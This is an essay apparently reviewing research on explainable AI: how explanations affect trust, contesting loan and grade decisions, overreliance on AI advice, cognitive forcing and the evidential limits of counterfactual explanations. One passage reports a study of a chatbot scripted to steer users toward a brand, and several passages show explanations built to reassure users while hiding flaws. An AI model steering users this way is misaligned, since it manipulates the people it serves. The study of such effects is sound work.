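An applicant who accepts a refusal may believe it was correct, or she may think it was wrong but adjust her plans anyway. She may also decide not to challenge it for reasons largely unrelated to whether it was correct. Most of these experiments measured opinions, which are weak evidence of whether people would adjust their plans or challenge a decision.

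Some of the E-meter's users seem to have believed its readings, but Bauer and Gill's borrowers moved towards predictions they considered unreliable. Springer and colleagues also describe KnowMe, an earlier program that inferred people's personalities from their social media posts and let them correct the results. Users hesitated to correct it even when they disagreed with it or felt it had portrayed them badly. They could challenge the result immediately and for free, unlike most people a bank has turned down.

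A simple calculation shows why belief and challenge can come apart. Suppose that an applicant thinks there is a probability *q* that the refusal was wrong, and a probability *r* that the bank would reverse a wrong refusal if she appealed. If the loan is worth *B* to her and an appeal costs *c* in time and trouble, then an appeal is worthwhile when

*q* × *r* × *B* > *c*.

Suppose a bank refuses an applicant a loan that is worth £500 to her. If she is 90% sure that the refusal was wrong but thinks the bank would reverse only one wrong refusal in ten, an appeal is worth £45 to her. She will not appeal if it takes an afternoon that she values at £60. Another applicant, for whom a loan is also worth £500, thinks there is only a 30% chance that his refusal was wrong. But if his bank reverses 80% of its wrong refusals, an appeal is worth £120 to him, and he should make one if it takes only a few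 minutes.

A persuasive reason could lower *q*, whether or not the refusal was correct. A reason that includes a fact she can dispute, such as her recorded income, could raise both *q* and *r*. A polite reason might change neither but make her less angry, and people sometimes appeal out of anger even when an appeal isn't worth the trouble.

Researchers could tell these effects apart by giving people right and wrong decisions about themselves, with and without reasons, and letting them appeal at a small cost. They would need to count appeals against right and wrong decisions separately, and ask people who did not appeal whether they thought the decision was correct.

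## When does more transparency lower trust?

In several experiments, people affected by a decision found it, or the system behind it, more acceptable when they were given reasons. In other experiments, people who learned more about how a system worked trusted it less. Losing trust is a bad result only if the trust was justified, although researchers often say that transparency "backfires" in such cases.

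### Peer grades in an online course

Kizilcec (2016) got the idea for an experiment in *How Much Information?* from a university class where students had noticed that some teaching assistants graded more harshly than others. The students calmed down when the instructor promised to adjust the grades statistically, but became upset again when they saw both the original and the adjusted grades.

Kizilcec looked for the same pattern in an online course whose learners graded one another's essays. Software combined the peers' grades and corrected for graders who seemed too harsh, too generous or unreliable. The 103 learners had also graded their own essays, so Kizilcec knew roughly what grade each expected.

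Learners received their grade with one of three randomly assigned levels of information. The 39 at the lowest level read one sentence that called it "the grade you received from your peers" and did not mention the correction. The 34 at the middle level read that the grade came from their peers' grades, "adjusted for their bias and accuracy in grading", and saw the name of the statistical method. The 30 at the highest level read the same text and also saw each peer's original grade and how the software had adjusted it.

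Learners then rated how well they understood the calculation, how fair and accurate the process was, and how much they trusted their peers to grade fairly. Kizilcec averaged these ratings into a trust score from 0 to 6. He counted a learner's expectations as violated if her grade was more than two points below the one she had given herself.

| Information | Mean trust, lower grade than expected | Mean trust, other learners |
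|---|---|---|
| Least | 3.02 | 4.18 |
| Middle | 3.72 | 3.70 |
| Most | 2.77 | 3.89 |

Disappointed learners trusted the system much less than the others did at the lowest and highest levels of transparency, but not at the middle level. Kizilcec concluded that explaining the procedure restored their trust and that the extra detail reduced it again. He advised designers to offer "not too little and not too much" transparency.

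At the middle level of information, however, the gap in trust between disappointed learners and the rest closed because trust was 0.70 points higher than at the lowest level among the disappointed and 0.48 points lower among the rest. Kizilcec showed that the gap varied with the level of information (p = .035) but did not report direct comparisons between levels among the disappointed. The published figures imply about 21 disappointed learners at the lowest level and 14 at the highest. If half of the middle group was disappointed too, a rough check suggests that the rise in their trust from 3.02 at the lowest level to 3.72 at the middle level is not significant (p of about .07), but the fall to 2.77 at the highest level is (p of about .03).

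The trust scores also come only from a questionnaire. Kizilcec did not measure whether anyone disputed a grade or left the course. Learners' understanding was part of the score, so anyone who found the extra figures confusing would have scored lower on trust for that reason alone. Learners did report understanding the calculation less well at the highest level of transparency than at the middle one.

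Nobody established whether the disappointing grades were wrong, which is the most serious gap. A learner might have overrated her essay, or her peers might have underrated it. Kizilcec cites earlier research on an online course in which 66% of median peer grades fell within 10% of the instructor's, so peer grades are sometimes wrong. A learner at the highest level of transparency might have seen that her peers disagreed widely, or that the software had lowered a grade she thought fair. A learner at the middle level could see neither. Apart from her grade, she got the same generic explanation as everyone else at that level, where she read that the software had dealt with bias but had no way to check.

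### Colouring the words behind a reading

The E-meter that Springer, Hollis and Whittaker tested moved at random, but Springer and Whittaker later built a working one, described in *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart* (2018). It gave each of 600 words a positive or negative weight, learned from 6,249 short diary entries whose writers had rated their own moods. Its readings differed from the writers' ratings by about 16 points out of 100 on average.

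One version showed only the gauge, while the other also coloured each word green, orange or red according to its weight. The program did little more than add up these weights, so the colours were an unusually faithful explanation.

In the first study, 12 students used the E-meter while thinking aloud. Six saw the colours from the start, and six saw them only after they had finished writing. One student in the second group had called the gauge inaccurate but excused it after seeing the colours. The student reasoned that it had rated a sentence about a best friend's arrest as partly positive because of the words "my best friend". Another student in that group had a theory of how the gauge worked, but said after seeing the colours that the theory was falling apart.

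In the second study, 18 of 41 online participants saw the colours and 23 saw only the gauge. Springer and Whittaker measured expectation violation as the distance between how positive people thought their writing was and how positive they thought the E-meter had judged it to be. Without colours, people rated the E-meter's accuracy almost entirely by this mismatch (a correlation of −.90). With colours, the correlation was −.18, too weak to distinguish from zero in a group this small. Their statistical model gives

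effect of colours on perceived accuracy = −1.41 + 1.06 × mismatch.

The colours therefore lowered the accuracy rating by 1.4 points when the reading matched a person's own view exactly. They made no difference when the two differed by about 1.3 points, and raised the rating by 1.8 points when they differed by 3.

Springer and Whittaker explain this by arguing that people want to know why a result occurred when it surprises them, and are reassured to see that the program is at least doing something sensible. When the result is what they expected, the extra detail mainly draws their attention to flaws. In a companion paper, *What Are You Hiding?* (2018), they write that transparency "limits the damage done" when a prediction violates expectations.

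This result looks worrying for error detection because the colours raised opinions of the E-meter among people it had probably misread and lowered them among those it had read correctly. People know their own feelings fairly well, so a large mismatch between those feelings and the E-meter's reading was a good sign that the reading was wrong.

But participants were rating the E-meter as a whole, and the colours helped them judge it. One person had written "I was not thrilled" and saw that the program treated "thrilled" as very positive. If a program ignores the word "not", its correct readings are partly luck, and a user who notices this has good reason to rate it lower. A user with a wrong reading could see that most of her words had sensible colours. Everyone used the same program, so ratings that depended less on a single reading may have been fairer assessments of it. But someone reassured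 about the program in general may also stop objecting to what it got wrong about her.

Springer and Whittaker present their account as consistent with Kizilcec's results, but the fullest information had opposite effects on surprised people in the two experiments. In Kizilcec's course, those who received it reported the lowest trust, whereas in Springer and Whittaker's E-meter experiment they perceived the system as more accurate. Kizilcec draws on dual-process theory to argue that people examine information closely only when something has surprised them. Hunsicker and colleagues found that overseers who were more surprised by a score corrected it more. Surprise may therefore predict who will react to an explanation, but whether they then trust the system more or less seems to depend on what the explanation reveals.

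### Uneven shares and unwelcome data

Lee, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *Procedural Justice in Algorithmic Fairness*, gave people an explanation that could reveal an unequal outcome. Seventy-one people, in 23 groups of two to seven, shared snacks and drinks to take home. Each person spread points over the items to show how much they wanted each one, and a program divided the items by a mathematical standard of fairness. Participants rated the result three times: before any explanation, after reading how the program worked and seeing a table of everyone's points and items, and after a chance to change the division together.

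| What people rated (1–7) | Before explanation | After explanation | After chance to change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own share, rated fair at first (44 people) | 6.50 | 5.89 | 6.48 |
| Own share, rated less fair at first (27) | 3.56 | 4.04 | 5.22 |
| Whole division, rated fair at first (28) | 6.36 | 6.14 | 6.36 |
| Whole division, rated less fair at first (43) | 3.77 | 4.32 | 5.63 |

The explanation seems to have moved both groups' ratings towards the middle. Some of this would have happened anyway, because people who give an extreme rating tend to give a milder one next time. Across all 71 people, the average rating of their own share fell slightly, from 5.38 to 5.19, and the average rating of the whole division rose from 4.79 to 5.04.

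In interviews afterwards, many people said they had lost confidence because the table showed that some members had received far less of what they wanted than others. One man who had done better than the others complained that the program had favoured his choices. Eight people discovered that they disagreed with the definition of fairness the program used, for instance because they put more weight on equal shares. These people were judging the division on accurate information about it.

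The gains in confidence are more mixed. Some people had wrongly assumed that others had missed out until they saw the table. But 12 people began blaming the users instead of the program, and one said of anyone who found the result unfair, "that's your fault". Seven found it hard to say they were dissatisfied in the group discussion because the figures suggested that they had done well. One woman had not received what she wanted, but felt unable to say so when everyone could see that she had got her second choice. An explanation can therefore discourage people from complaining even if they are still dissatisfied. Only a few dollars' worth of food was at stake, and Lee and colleagues had no comparison group that repeated the ratings without an explanation.

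An explanation for an advert can reveal a fault in how a company obtained its information, even when the advert itself is harmless. In *Why Am I Seeing This Ad?*, Kim, Barasz and John (2019) had 449 people browse films, then showed them all the same advert for an online bookshop. One group saw no explanation, one read that the advert was based on their clicks on the same website, and one read that it was based on their clicks on another website. Average interest in the shop was 3.87 out of 7 with no explanation, 3.56 with the same-site explanation and 2.83 with the other-site explanation. Only the last was significantly lower than the others.

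A second experiment, with 348 people, compared facts people had stated about themselves with facts the company had inferred. Interest was 2.96 when people were given no reason for the advert, 3.10 when they were told it used stated facts, and 2.52 when they were told it used inferred ones. In separate tests, people expected both kinds of advert to suit them about equally well, but found tracking across websites and inference less acceptable. They seem to have objected to how the company got the data rather than doubted the advert's relevance.

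Kim, Barasz and John also tested acceptable reasons on the websites of two loyalty schemes. Changing the title "Recommended" to "Recommended based on your clicks on our site" raised the click rate on the products from 9% to 10%. On the other site, a title that mentioned what customers had shared raised it from 8% to 12%. Since disclosing acceptable practices can increase clicks, a company can explain those and leave out the ones customers would object to.

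### A loan model with a known bias

In *Evaluating the Impact of Explainable AI on Trust in AI-Assisted Code Review* (2026), software engineers trusted an AI reviewer more with full explanations than with none, so the fullest version did not lower trust. In *When Robots Say No* (2025), a robot's behaviour damaged people's trust, which recovered further if the robot explained itself (a mean of 7.89, against 6.21 without an explanation). This resembles the recovery at Kizilcec's middle level. But a participant in *Trust in Transparency* (2025) lost trust after noticing that a system treated similar incomes inconsistently. Students in *The Effect of Transparency on Students' Perceptions of AI Graders* (2026) accepted an automatic grader for practice but wanted a person to check the grades that counted.

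The most useful of the new studies, *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?* (Kaufman, Endres and colleagues, 2025), used a system with a flaw that the researchers had measured. They trained a model to recommend loans from census data, and in a test it approved 24% of men and 1.4% of women. They showed its decisions on a series of applicants to 818 people, most of whom knew little about machine learning. The series included a man and a woman who differed only in gender but got different results. Each participant saw one of several kinds of local explanation, all presented as charts.

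Kaufman and colleagues found that, across six existing chart designs, people who understood the model better trusted it less (a correlation of −.28). After the researchers controlled for how biased people thought the model was, understanding no longer predicted trust.

Three experiments then changed one thing at a time:

| Change | Perceived bias | Trust |
|---|---|---|
| Clearer figures, same biased model | +0.22 | −0.26 |
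| Fairer model, same clear chart | −0.33 | +0.44 |
| Chart that made bias harder to notice, same biased model | −0.27 | +0.20 |

The figures are in standard deviations. Clearer charts lowered trust in a model that did not deserve it. But the researchers could also raise trust by adding detail to the chart that obscured the bias, while people's scores on questions about the model's decisions barely changed. A company that judged its explanations by trust alone would count the added detail as an improvement. Making the model fairer raised trust about twice as much, but it takes more work than redrawing a chart.

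People's distrust was not always justified. Some considered even the fairer model discriminatory because its inputs included sex and age. People also trusted the model far more when they thought it would lend to them or would be right to refuse them. Because the researchers tested clearer figures only on the biased model, they could not show whether the same figures would have lowered trust in a fair one.

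### A failed explanation or a useful warning?

Designers usually treat lost trust as a failure, assuming that the system works reasonably well and that too much detail confuses people or makes them dwell on small errors. Kizilcec recommends explaining the procedure and suggests offering this explanation to people disappointed by their results. Springer and Whittaker suggest that consumer apps could hide some of their complexity, or colour only the words the system is sure about. They make an exception for settings such as medicine, where users need to question predictions and errors have serious consequences.

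More transparency can make people distrust a system without good reason. The peer-grading software used a type of correction that, according to research Kizilcec cites, made grades about 30% more accurate. Someone who rejects corrected grades because the adjustments look odd may end up preferring a worse method. Confusion is also a real harm, and distrusting a system because its table of figures is hard to follow doesn't show that anything is wrong with it.

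On the other view, distrust is right when an explanation exposes a flaw. The people who noticed "thrilled", the uneven shares and the lower approval rate for women had all understood something correctly. If a designer removes the detail that exposed the flaw, trust recovers even though the flaw remains. Following the advice to aim for moderate transparency then means choosing whichever explanation reassures people most.

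Kizilcec's suggestion of targeting disappointed people increases this risk. Wrongly low grades will be more common among people who received less than they expected. These people would get a reassuring general text that reads the same whether their grade was right or wrong. Lee and colleagues also warned that once makers learn that transparency lowers their ratings among people who get less, they might either treat those people better or be less transparent with them.

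Advice to advertisers suggests a solution that doesn't depend on which of these views is right. Drawing on the work of Kim, Barasz and John, Boston University's *Can online ad transparency enhance ad effectiveness?* advises companies to avoid sensitive information, use data judiciously and justify collecting it. Most of this advice changes how companies handle data rather than how they explain it.

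For the peer grades, the published data fit either view. If a share *w* of the disappointing grades was wrong, then

observed fall in trust = *w* × (fall among the wrongly graded) + (1 − *w*) × (fall among the rightly graded).

Trust among disappointed learners was 0.95 points lower at the highest level of transparency than at the middle one. Suppose half of their grades were wrong. Trust could have fallen by 0.95 points among both the correctly and the wrongly graded, or by 1.9 points among the wrongly graded only. Equal falls would support the designers, because the extra detail would have reduced trust without helping anyone recognise a bad grade. A fall only among the wrongly graded would mean that the detail had helped them recognise bad grades, and that the middle text had kept them trusting the system despite those grades.

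To test whether more transparency lowers trust equally for right and wrong grades, an instructor could grade every essay without seeing the peers' grades. Researchers could then compare trust at the middle and highest levels of transparency, separately for right and wrong grades. They should also test whether learners understood the figures, to help identify confusion, and let them request a regrade that takes a little of their time. If trust scores varied as much as Kizilcec's did, researchers would need about 40 disappointed learners in each of the four groups to have a good chance of detecting a one-point difference between the fall in trust for right grades and the fall for wrong ones. Kizilcec had about 14 at the highest level.

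The evidence for treating distrust as a warning is strongest when researchers knew the system was flawed, as with the loan model. If nobody has checked the decisions, a designer who chooses the explanation people trust most cannot know whether it also hides mistakes best.

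## Why do explanations persuade without informing, and what weakens the effect?

People often follow wrong advice more readily when it comes with an explanation. Researchers have offered four main accounts of why, each suggesting a different remedy. If people ignore an explanation's content, an interface could help by making them slow down. But if they find the content too much trouble to check, slowing them down will achieve little unless checking also becomes easier.

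### Four accounts

The cue account draws on dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, effortful thinking. People make most daily decisions using fast thinking and mental shortcuts. One shortcut may be to accept advice because it comes with a reason, without examining the reason. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, argue that designers wrongly assume people will analyse every explanation they see. Kizilcec's argument about surprise rests on the same theory.

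According to the competence account, an explanation makes the whole system look capable, so people follow any of its outputs more readily. Buçinca and colleagues also favour a version of this account, in which people form a general view of the system instead of weighing each suggestion. Fluent text may be an especially strong sign of competence. Welzel and Vincent (2026), in *Overreliance in Writing Tasks*, note that people take a consistent tone and a well-structured argument as evidence of real thought, and that AI systems can imitate both.

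The illusion account holds that an explanation makes people feel they understand more than they do. The psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil described this "illusion of explanatory depth" in 2002. They asked people to rate how well they understood everyday devices such as zips, and people lowered their ratings after trying to explain step by step how the devices worked. In *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!* (2021), Chromik and colleagues found a similar drop in ratings when they tested people's understanding of a model after showing them its local explanations.

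The cost account treats overreliance as a choice. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against what they could gain from it. Suppose an overseer thinks there is a probability *w* that a piece of advice is wrong, and a probability *d* that a check would expose the error. If correcting the error is worth *B* to her and a check costs *k* in time and effort, then checking is worthwhile when

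*w* × *d* × *B* > *k*.

Each account makes a prediction that could turn out to be false.

| Account | Result that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Cue | People follow a senseless or unreadable reason less often than a plausible one |
| Competence | Explanations increase overreliance without increasing trust in the system |
| Illusion | People who discover how little they understand still follow as much wrong advice |
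| Cost | Easier checks and larger rewards leave overreliance unchanged |

More than one account could be true, and some results fit several. For example, a larger reward might make checking worth the effort, but it might also prompt people to think more slowly.

### Mazes with a visible mistake

Vasconcelos and colleagues ran five experiments with 731 people to test the idea that people accept wrong suggestions because checking them takes effort. Participants had to work out which of four exits a maze led to, with suggestions from a simulated AI system. In most of the experiments, the system was right 80% of the time. Some participants saw only the suggested exit, while others also saw the system's route highlighted on the maze. Whenever the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so anyone who traced it could find the mistake.

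The highlighted route reduced overreliance in large mazes (50 by 50 squares) but made no detectable difference in small ones (10 by 10). The cost account predicts this, because tracing a route is much less work than solving a large maze, but only slightly less than solving a small one. The researchers had also predicted a reduction in medium mazes (25 by 25), but those results were inconclusive.

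To make the explanation harder to use, they gave another group the route as a list of directions, such as "left, up, right", printed beside the maze. In both medium and large mazes, this group followed more wrong suggestions than people who saw the highlighted route. They did no better or worse than people who received no explanation.

That last result counts against the cue and competence accounts, since a written reason should have made people more willing to follow the system. But it comes from an exploratory analysis, and a list of directions is not much like the fluent reasons that persuaded people in other experiments. The researchers also tried to keep trust out of the experiment by calling the outputs "suggestions", reminding participants that they could reject them, and letting everyone see the system make mistakes during training. The maze experiment is therefore a weak test of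 whether explanations make a system look competent.

In one experiment, people also followed fewer wrong suggestions when they were paid more for correct answers. The 114 participants earned 1 cent for each large maze they got right in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other half. For someone who thinks that one suggestion in five is wrong, a check that would expose any error is worth an average of 0.2 cents at the lower rate and 10 cents at the higher one. Everyone experienced both rates, and the contrast may have made the effect larger.

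In the final experiment, people gave up part of their possible earnings to get an explanation. They gave up more for a highlighted route than for written directions, and more for a highlighted route in medium mazes than in small ones. This suggests they recognised which explanations would save them effort.

In the most extreme version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this followed a wrong suggestion. They could tell at a glance that the system was wrong, which shows that people can reject advice when its errors are obvious. But a real system that could detect its own errors well enough to mark them in blue could avoid making them.

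The main obstacle to applying the maze results to decisions about people is that errors were easy to see in the maze. Vasconcelos and colleagues deliberately used explanations that exposed every error, and the maze contained all the information needed to find it. A chart of the factors behind a loan refusal has nothing as clear as a line crossing a wall to reveal a mistake. In the job-applicant experiment by Hunsicker and colleagues, the charts did contradict the CVs beside them, but finding the contradiction took more effort than spotting an error in the maze.

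### Making people think before they accept advice

In a study of 199 people, Buçinca and colleagues tested three forms of cognitive forcing, in which an interface makes people think before they see or accept advice. Participants looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with fewer carbohydrates but a similar flavour. A simulated AI suggested both, and it misidentified the ingredient in a quarter of the meals.

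Some people saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, and some of them also saw how confident the system was. With the forcing designs, people had to click a button to see the suggestion, make their own decision first, or wait 30 seconds. Others had no AI help. The results for the first step, picking the ingredient to remove, were as follows.

| Result | No AI | Immediate explanation | Cognitive forcing |
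|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions followed | – | 64% | 48% |
| Right ingredient picked when the suggestion was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Right ingredient picked across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people still did much worse on these meals than people without AI help. Forcing also barely changed accuracy across all meals. Since a quarter of the suggestions were wrong, the figures imply that when the suggestion was right, people picked the right ingredient about 72% of the time with immediate explanations and about 67% with forcing. Forcing apparently led people to reject some good advice along with the bad. For the full decision, which included the replacement, people followed 30% of wrong suggestions with immediate explanations and 26% with forcing, a difference that could be due to chance.

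The reduction at the first step fits the cue account, but it doesn't show that people examined the explanations more carefully. People who never clicked the button didn't see the wrong suggestion, and those who had already chosen an ingredient may have just kept their choice. The experiment also had no group that saw suggestions without explanations, so it cannot show how much of the overreliance the explanations caused.

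Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex than the immediate ones (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). They also trusted the system slightly less (3.72 against 3.91) and were slightly less keen to use it often (3.62 against 3.78), but neither difference was statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues report a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. They base this partly on correlations showing that people who trusted the system more, or were keener to use it, did worse when it was wrong. But people who missed its mistakes would have had fewer complaints about it.

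Forcing may also help some people more than others. Among those who said they enjoyed demanding mental work, it raised the share of fully correct decisions on the wrong-suggestion meals from 2% to 11%. Among the rest, the rise from 3% to 6% was not significant. Both groups improved at the simpler task of picking the ingredient. Vasconcelos and colleagues found no related difference in how people used the highlighted routes in large mazes.

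### Later tests

Newer experiments have produced weaker results for cognitive forcing. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) had 214 people review AI-written drafts and the plans behind them, some of which contained deliberate errors. Before reviewing a draft, one group answered questions about the plan's assumptions, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

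People who considered assumptions missed significantly fewer errors than people who considered changes, and the paper presents this as evidence that the right questions reduce overreliance. But no group differed significantly from the control group. A further analysis that accounted for differences between people and tasks found lower odds of accurate feedback among people who considered assumptions than in the control group. Participants thought the questions about changes were more helpful, although the people who answered them missed the most errors.

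*AI Watchdog* (2026) tested warnings in conversations with a chatbot scripted to steer people, for instance towards a particular brand. People followed 71.7% of its slanted recommendations without warnings and 53.7% with a well-timed warning. When they also had to write a reply to the warning, it had no detectable benefit over no warning. The researchers suggest that writing took attention away from the chatbot's message, though they did not measure attention. Each group had only 30 people, so the experiment could have missed a modest benefit.

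*AI Watchdog* also cites an experiment by Vejandla and colleagues (2026) on mental health emergencies, in which cognitive forcing failed to counter biased AI advice. In an earlier experiment on such emergencies, reported in *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* (2022), biased advice swayed both clinicians and non-experts when it was given as a recommendation, but not when it was only a descriptive flag. It may be easier to keep people's judgement independent by withholding the recommendation than by making them reflect on it.

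A persuasive explanation may also undo the benefit of deciding first. In *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024), people made their own choice and then read an argument that the AI's choice was better. They followed about as much wrong advice as people who received an ordinary explanation. The researchers suspect that an argument aimed at a person's own answer was especially convincing. If so, people were responding to the explanation's content, which the cue account does not predict.

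*Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) concludes from earlier work that forcing reduces overreliance without improving people's ability to rely on the right outputs. The figures from the meal experiment are consistent with this. If an interface makes people more sceptical of everything, they will catch more errors but also reject more correct advice.

Later studies test the maze findings less directly. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, explanations also helped with law-school questions, which readers could check on the page, as they could a maze. Cited sources helped in Kim and colleagues' experiment. Blanchard and colleagues attribute this to sources making answers easier to check, and suggest that an explanation without sources may just make an answer feel complete. But making checking easier does not guarantee that people will do it, as Warren and colleagues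 found when they put the evidence on the same screen.

### Hundreds of files and little time

The experiments do not show whether these gains would hold in a busy office. Participants judged at most 30 test mazes or 26 meals, in sessions of about 15 to 20 minutes. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) notes that researchers have mostly tested forcing as a short-term measure within a single session.

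The gains may be smaller over a working day. In a thesis on AI support for high-stakes decisions, Zhang found that people were especially likely to over-rely on a system when decisions were difficult and after they had used it repeatedly. Feature-based explanations did not solve the problem. *Who Does What?* cites research in which forcing may have made people defer to AI more. It also mentions "alert fatigue", in which physicians stop paying attention to warnings when they see too many.

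Forcing also takes time on every case, even when the system is right. If each recommendation appeared after a 30-second delay, a loan officer with 200 files a day would spend 100 minutes waiting, and she probably wouldn't spend that time thinking about the applicants. Under the cost account, a deadline raises *k* because each minute spent on one file leaves less time for the others. She would therefore check fewer files, even if she knew that some recommendations were wrong.

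It might be better to tell the officer which files to check. Blanchard and colleagues describe research in which people caught more errors in three tasks after learning where a system tended to fail. But a general warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. If the officer learns that the system often underrates self-employed applicants, *w* rises for their files and she can spend her limited time on them, but somebody must first have found that weakness.

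### Readers who can check and readers who cannot

A weaker version of the cue account, in which people notice only whether a reason sounds plausible, fits the evidence better than one in which any reason will do. At the copying machine, people who gave an empty reason for a large favour were no more successful than people who gave none. In the health experiment by Sergeeva and colleagues, implausible reasons added little.

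The evidence for the competence account is mixed. In experiments by Papenmeier and colleagues and by Ooge and colleagues, some explanations made people follow a system more often without raising their reported trust. Both results come from weak measures or tests, but they suggest that people can rely on a system more without thinking better of it.

Few researchers have tested whether the illusion of understanding causes overreliance. The charts in the job-applicant experiment increased both felt understanding and overreliance, but the increase in felt understanding may not have caused the overreliance. To test this directly, researchers could ask people to explain how the system reached its output, check that doing so made them feel they understood less, and then count how many of the system's errors they caught. Ghosh and colleagues came closest to this test by asking people questions about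 assumptions, but the questions did not clearly help.

The theory that people weigh the effort of checking advice against the reward has the best experimental support, because Vasconcelos and colleagues changed both directly and overreliance changed as predicted. But the theory mainly explains why people fail to check. It doesn't explain why an explanation that makes checking no easier would lead people to follow more wrong advice than they would without one, as they did in several other experiments.

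It can explain this if a plausible reason also lowers *w*, the reader's suspicion that the advice is wrong. Suppose a correction is worth 50 points to an overseer, a check takes 6 points' worth of effort, and a check always exposes an error. If she thinks 20% of the advice is wrong, a check is worth 10 points, so she makes it. An explanation then halves the effort to 3 points but lowers her suspicion to 5%. A check is now worth only 2.5 points, so she skips it even though it has become easier. On this view, an explanation helps when it makes errors easier to find by more than it makes them seem unlikely.

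The effort of checking therefore best explains why overseers accept wrong decisions when they have the relevant facts and could find the error with some work. Even experts with access to the facts do not always find it. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Biased AI advice with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations did not help them recognise the bias.

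When people lack the facts, a check would reveal nothing, so *d* is zero and no reward, waiting time or clearer layout can make checking worthwhile. They can only judge whether the reason sounds plausible and whether the system seems competent. *Explaining the Unexplainable* (Sadeghi, Pöttgen and colleagues, 2024) studied this situation with 162 people, who classified items with help from a supposed AI system. The system chose its answers at random, but the tasks were so hard to judge that participants could not easily tell. Explanations written to justify these random answers made participants switch to them more often, feel more confident and trust the system more.

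The Eurovision experiment by Spillner and colleagues had a similar design and found no such effect, but it had half as many participants. Sadeghi and colleagues also had no easily checked task for comparison, so they could not confirm that difficulty of judging made people persuadable. They point out that a maze can be hard to solve but easy to verify, which may be why explanations had such different effects in the two experiments.

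A refused loan applicant can check in seconds whether the bank recorded her income correctly, and she has a strong reason to do so. But however carefully she thinks, she can't work out how often people like her default, because she doesn't have the bank's records.

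## Can an explanation show that a decision was wrong?

Even with an accurate explanation, a refused loan applicant may be unable to show that the refusal was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues prove this for three common kinds of explanation and describe other evidence that could justify reversing a decision.

### An error, but not necessarily hers

The decision that an applicant's features, *x*, warrant depends on her true probability of repayment and the bank's threshold, *τ*. With *Y* = 1 for repayment, it is

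*d*(*x*) = 1 (approve) if P(*Y* = 1 | *X* = *x*) > *τ*, and 0 (refuse) otherwise.

The bank has to rely on its model's estimate, *p̂*, and on the facts in its file, *x̃*, so its actual decision is

*d̂*(*x̃*) = 1 if *p̂*(*x̃*) > *τ*, and 0 otherwise.

If the two decisions differ, the applicant has good grounds for a reversal. But an explanation describes only the model, so she has to compare it with her own sense of how lending should work. Freiesleben and colleagues paired each kind of explanation with an intuition it might contradict, and assumed that the intuition was correct:

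- A counterfactual explanation might contradict the intuition that very similar people should get the same decision.
- LIME, which estimates how each feature pushes the output, might contradict the intuition that a higher income should not count against anyone.
- Anchors, a method that finds a short rule that nearly always settles the outcome in similar cases, might contradict the intuition that certain facts, such as large savings, should be enough for approval.

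In each case, they found that a contradiction proves only that the model is wrong about the applicant or someone similar. For example, a counterfactual explanation might show that the model approves one person and refuses another, even though the two are so alike that they deserve the same decision. The model must be wrong about one of them, but the explanation does not show which one.

The paper gives an example in which a single score, *x*, runs from 0 to 1 and equals the true probability of repayment. The bank approves anyone whose estimated probability is above 0.5, but its faulty model estimates 2*x* for scores below 0.5 and 2 − 2*x* for the rest. An applicant with a score of 0.2 gets an estimate of 0.4, so the bank refuses her, correctly, because she has only a 20% chance of repaying. Her counterfactual explanation is that she would have been approved with a score just above 0.25, where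 the estimate passes 0.5. But the bank should also refuse an applicant with that score, who has only about a 25% chance of repaying. The first applicant has found a real error in the model, but correcting it would not get her a loan.

The same model also refuses someone with a score of 0.8, who would probably repay. The estimate for her is also 0.4, and the nearest score that would be approved, just below 0.75, is equally close. She has a better clue that something is wrong, because a lower score would have got her the loan.

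An explanation may reveal an inconsistency without showing which decision was wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues trained a model on the records of German borrowers. It refused one applicant a loan of 1,344 but would have approved her for 1,382. This makes little sense, but the mistake could be either the refusal or the approval. In a test, the model classified 68% of applicants correctly. Approving everyone would have worked slightly better, since 70% of the borrowers in the data were good risks.

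A conflict with LIME proves even less. In the example with the single score, LIME would correctly show that the model's estimate falls as scores rise above 0.5, although the true probability rises. Yet the model rightly approves everyone with a score between 0.5 and 0.75, even though its estimates there are wrong. Leonelli (2026), in *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation*, adds that someone who disputes a LIME explanation is disputing an approximation of the model, not the model itself.

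These results are about proof, but a conflict can still be useful evidence. If the bank says approving the larger loan would have been right, it can hardly defend refusing the smaller one. If it says the approval would have been a mistake, it has found a fault in its model. Freiesleben and colleagues consider such evidence weak because most models make errors somewhere. The applicant's intuition may also be wrong. For example, a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old may be nearly identical, but the law may allow only the 18-year-old to take out a loan.

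Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, reach a related conclusion by asking what an explanation adds to the decision alone. They call an explanation informative if it rules out some of the ways the model might treat a random sample of other cases. If the model could be arbitrarily complex, several popular kinds of explanation, including counterfactuals and Anchors, are not informative. They can be informative if the recipient knows that the model is simple, or that its output changes only slowly as the inputs change. A bank could therefore make its explanations more useful by also telling applicants how stable its decisions are.

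### Which faults can a counterfactual reveal?

Huang and Grote set a lower bar, asking whether an explanation gives someone enough evidence to trigger a review rather than to overturn the decision. They also consider moral faults, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately left out, and describe three ways decisions go wrong.

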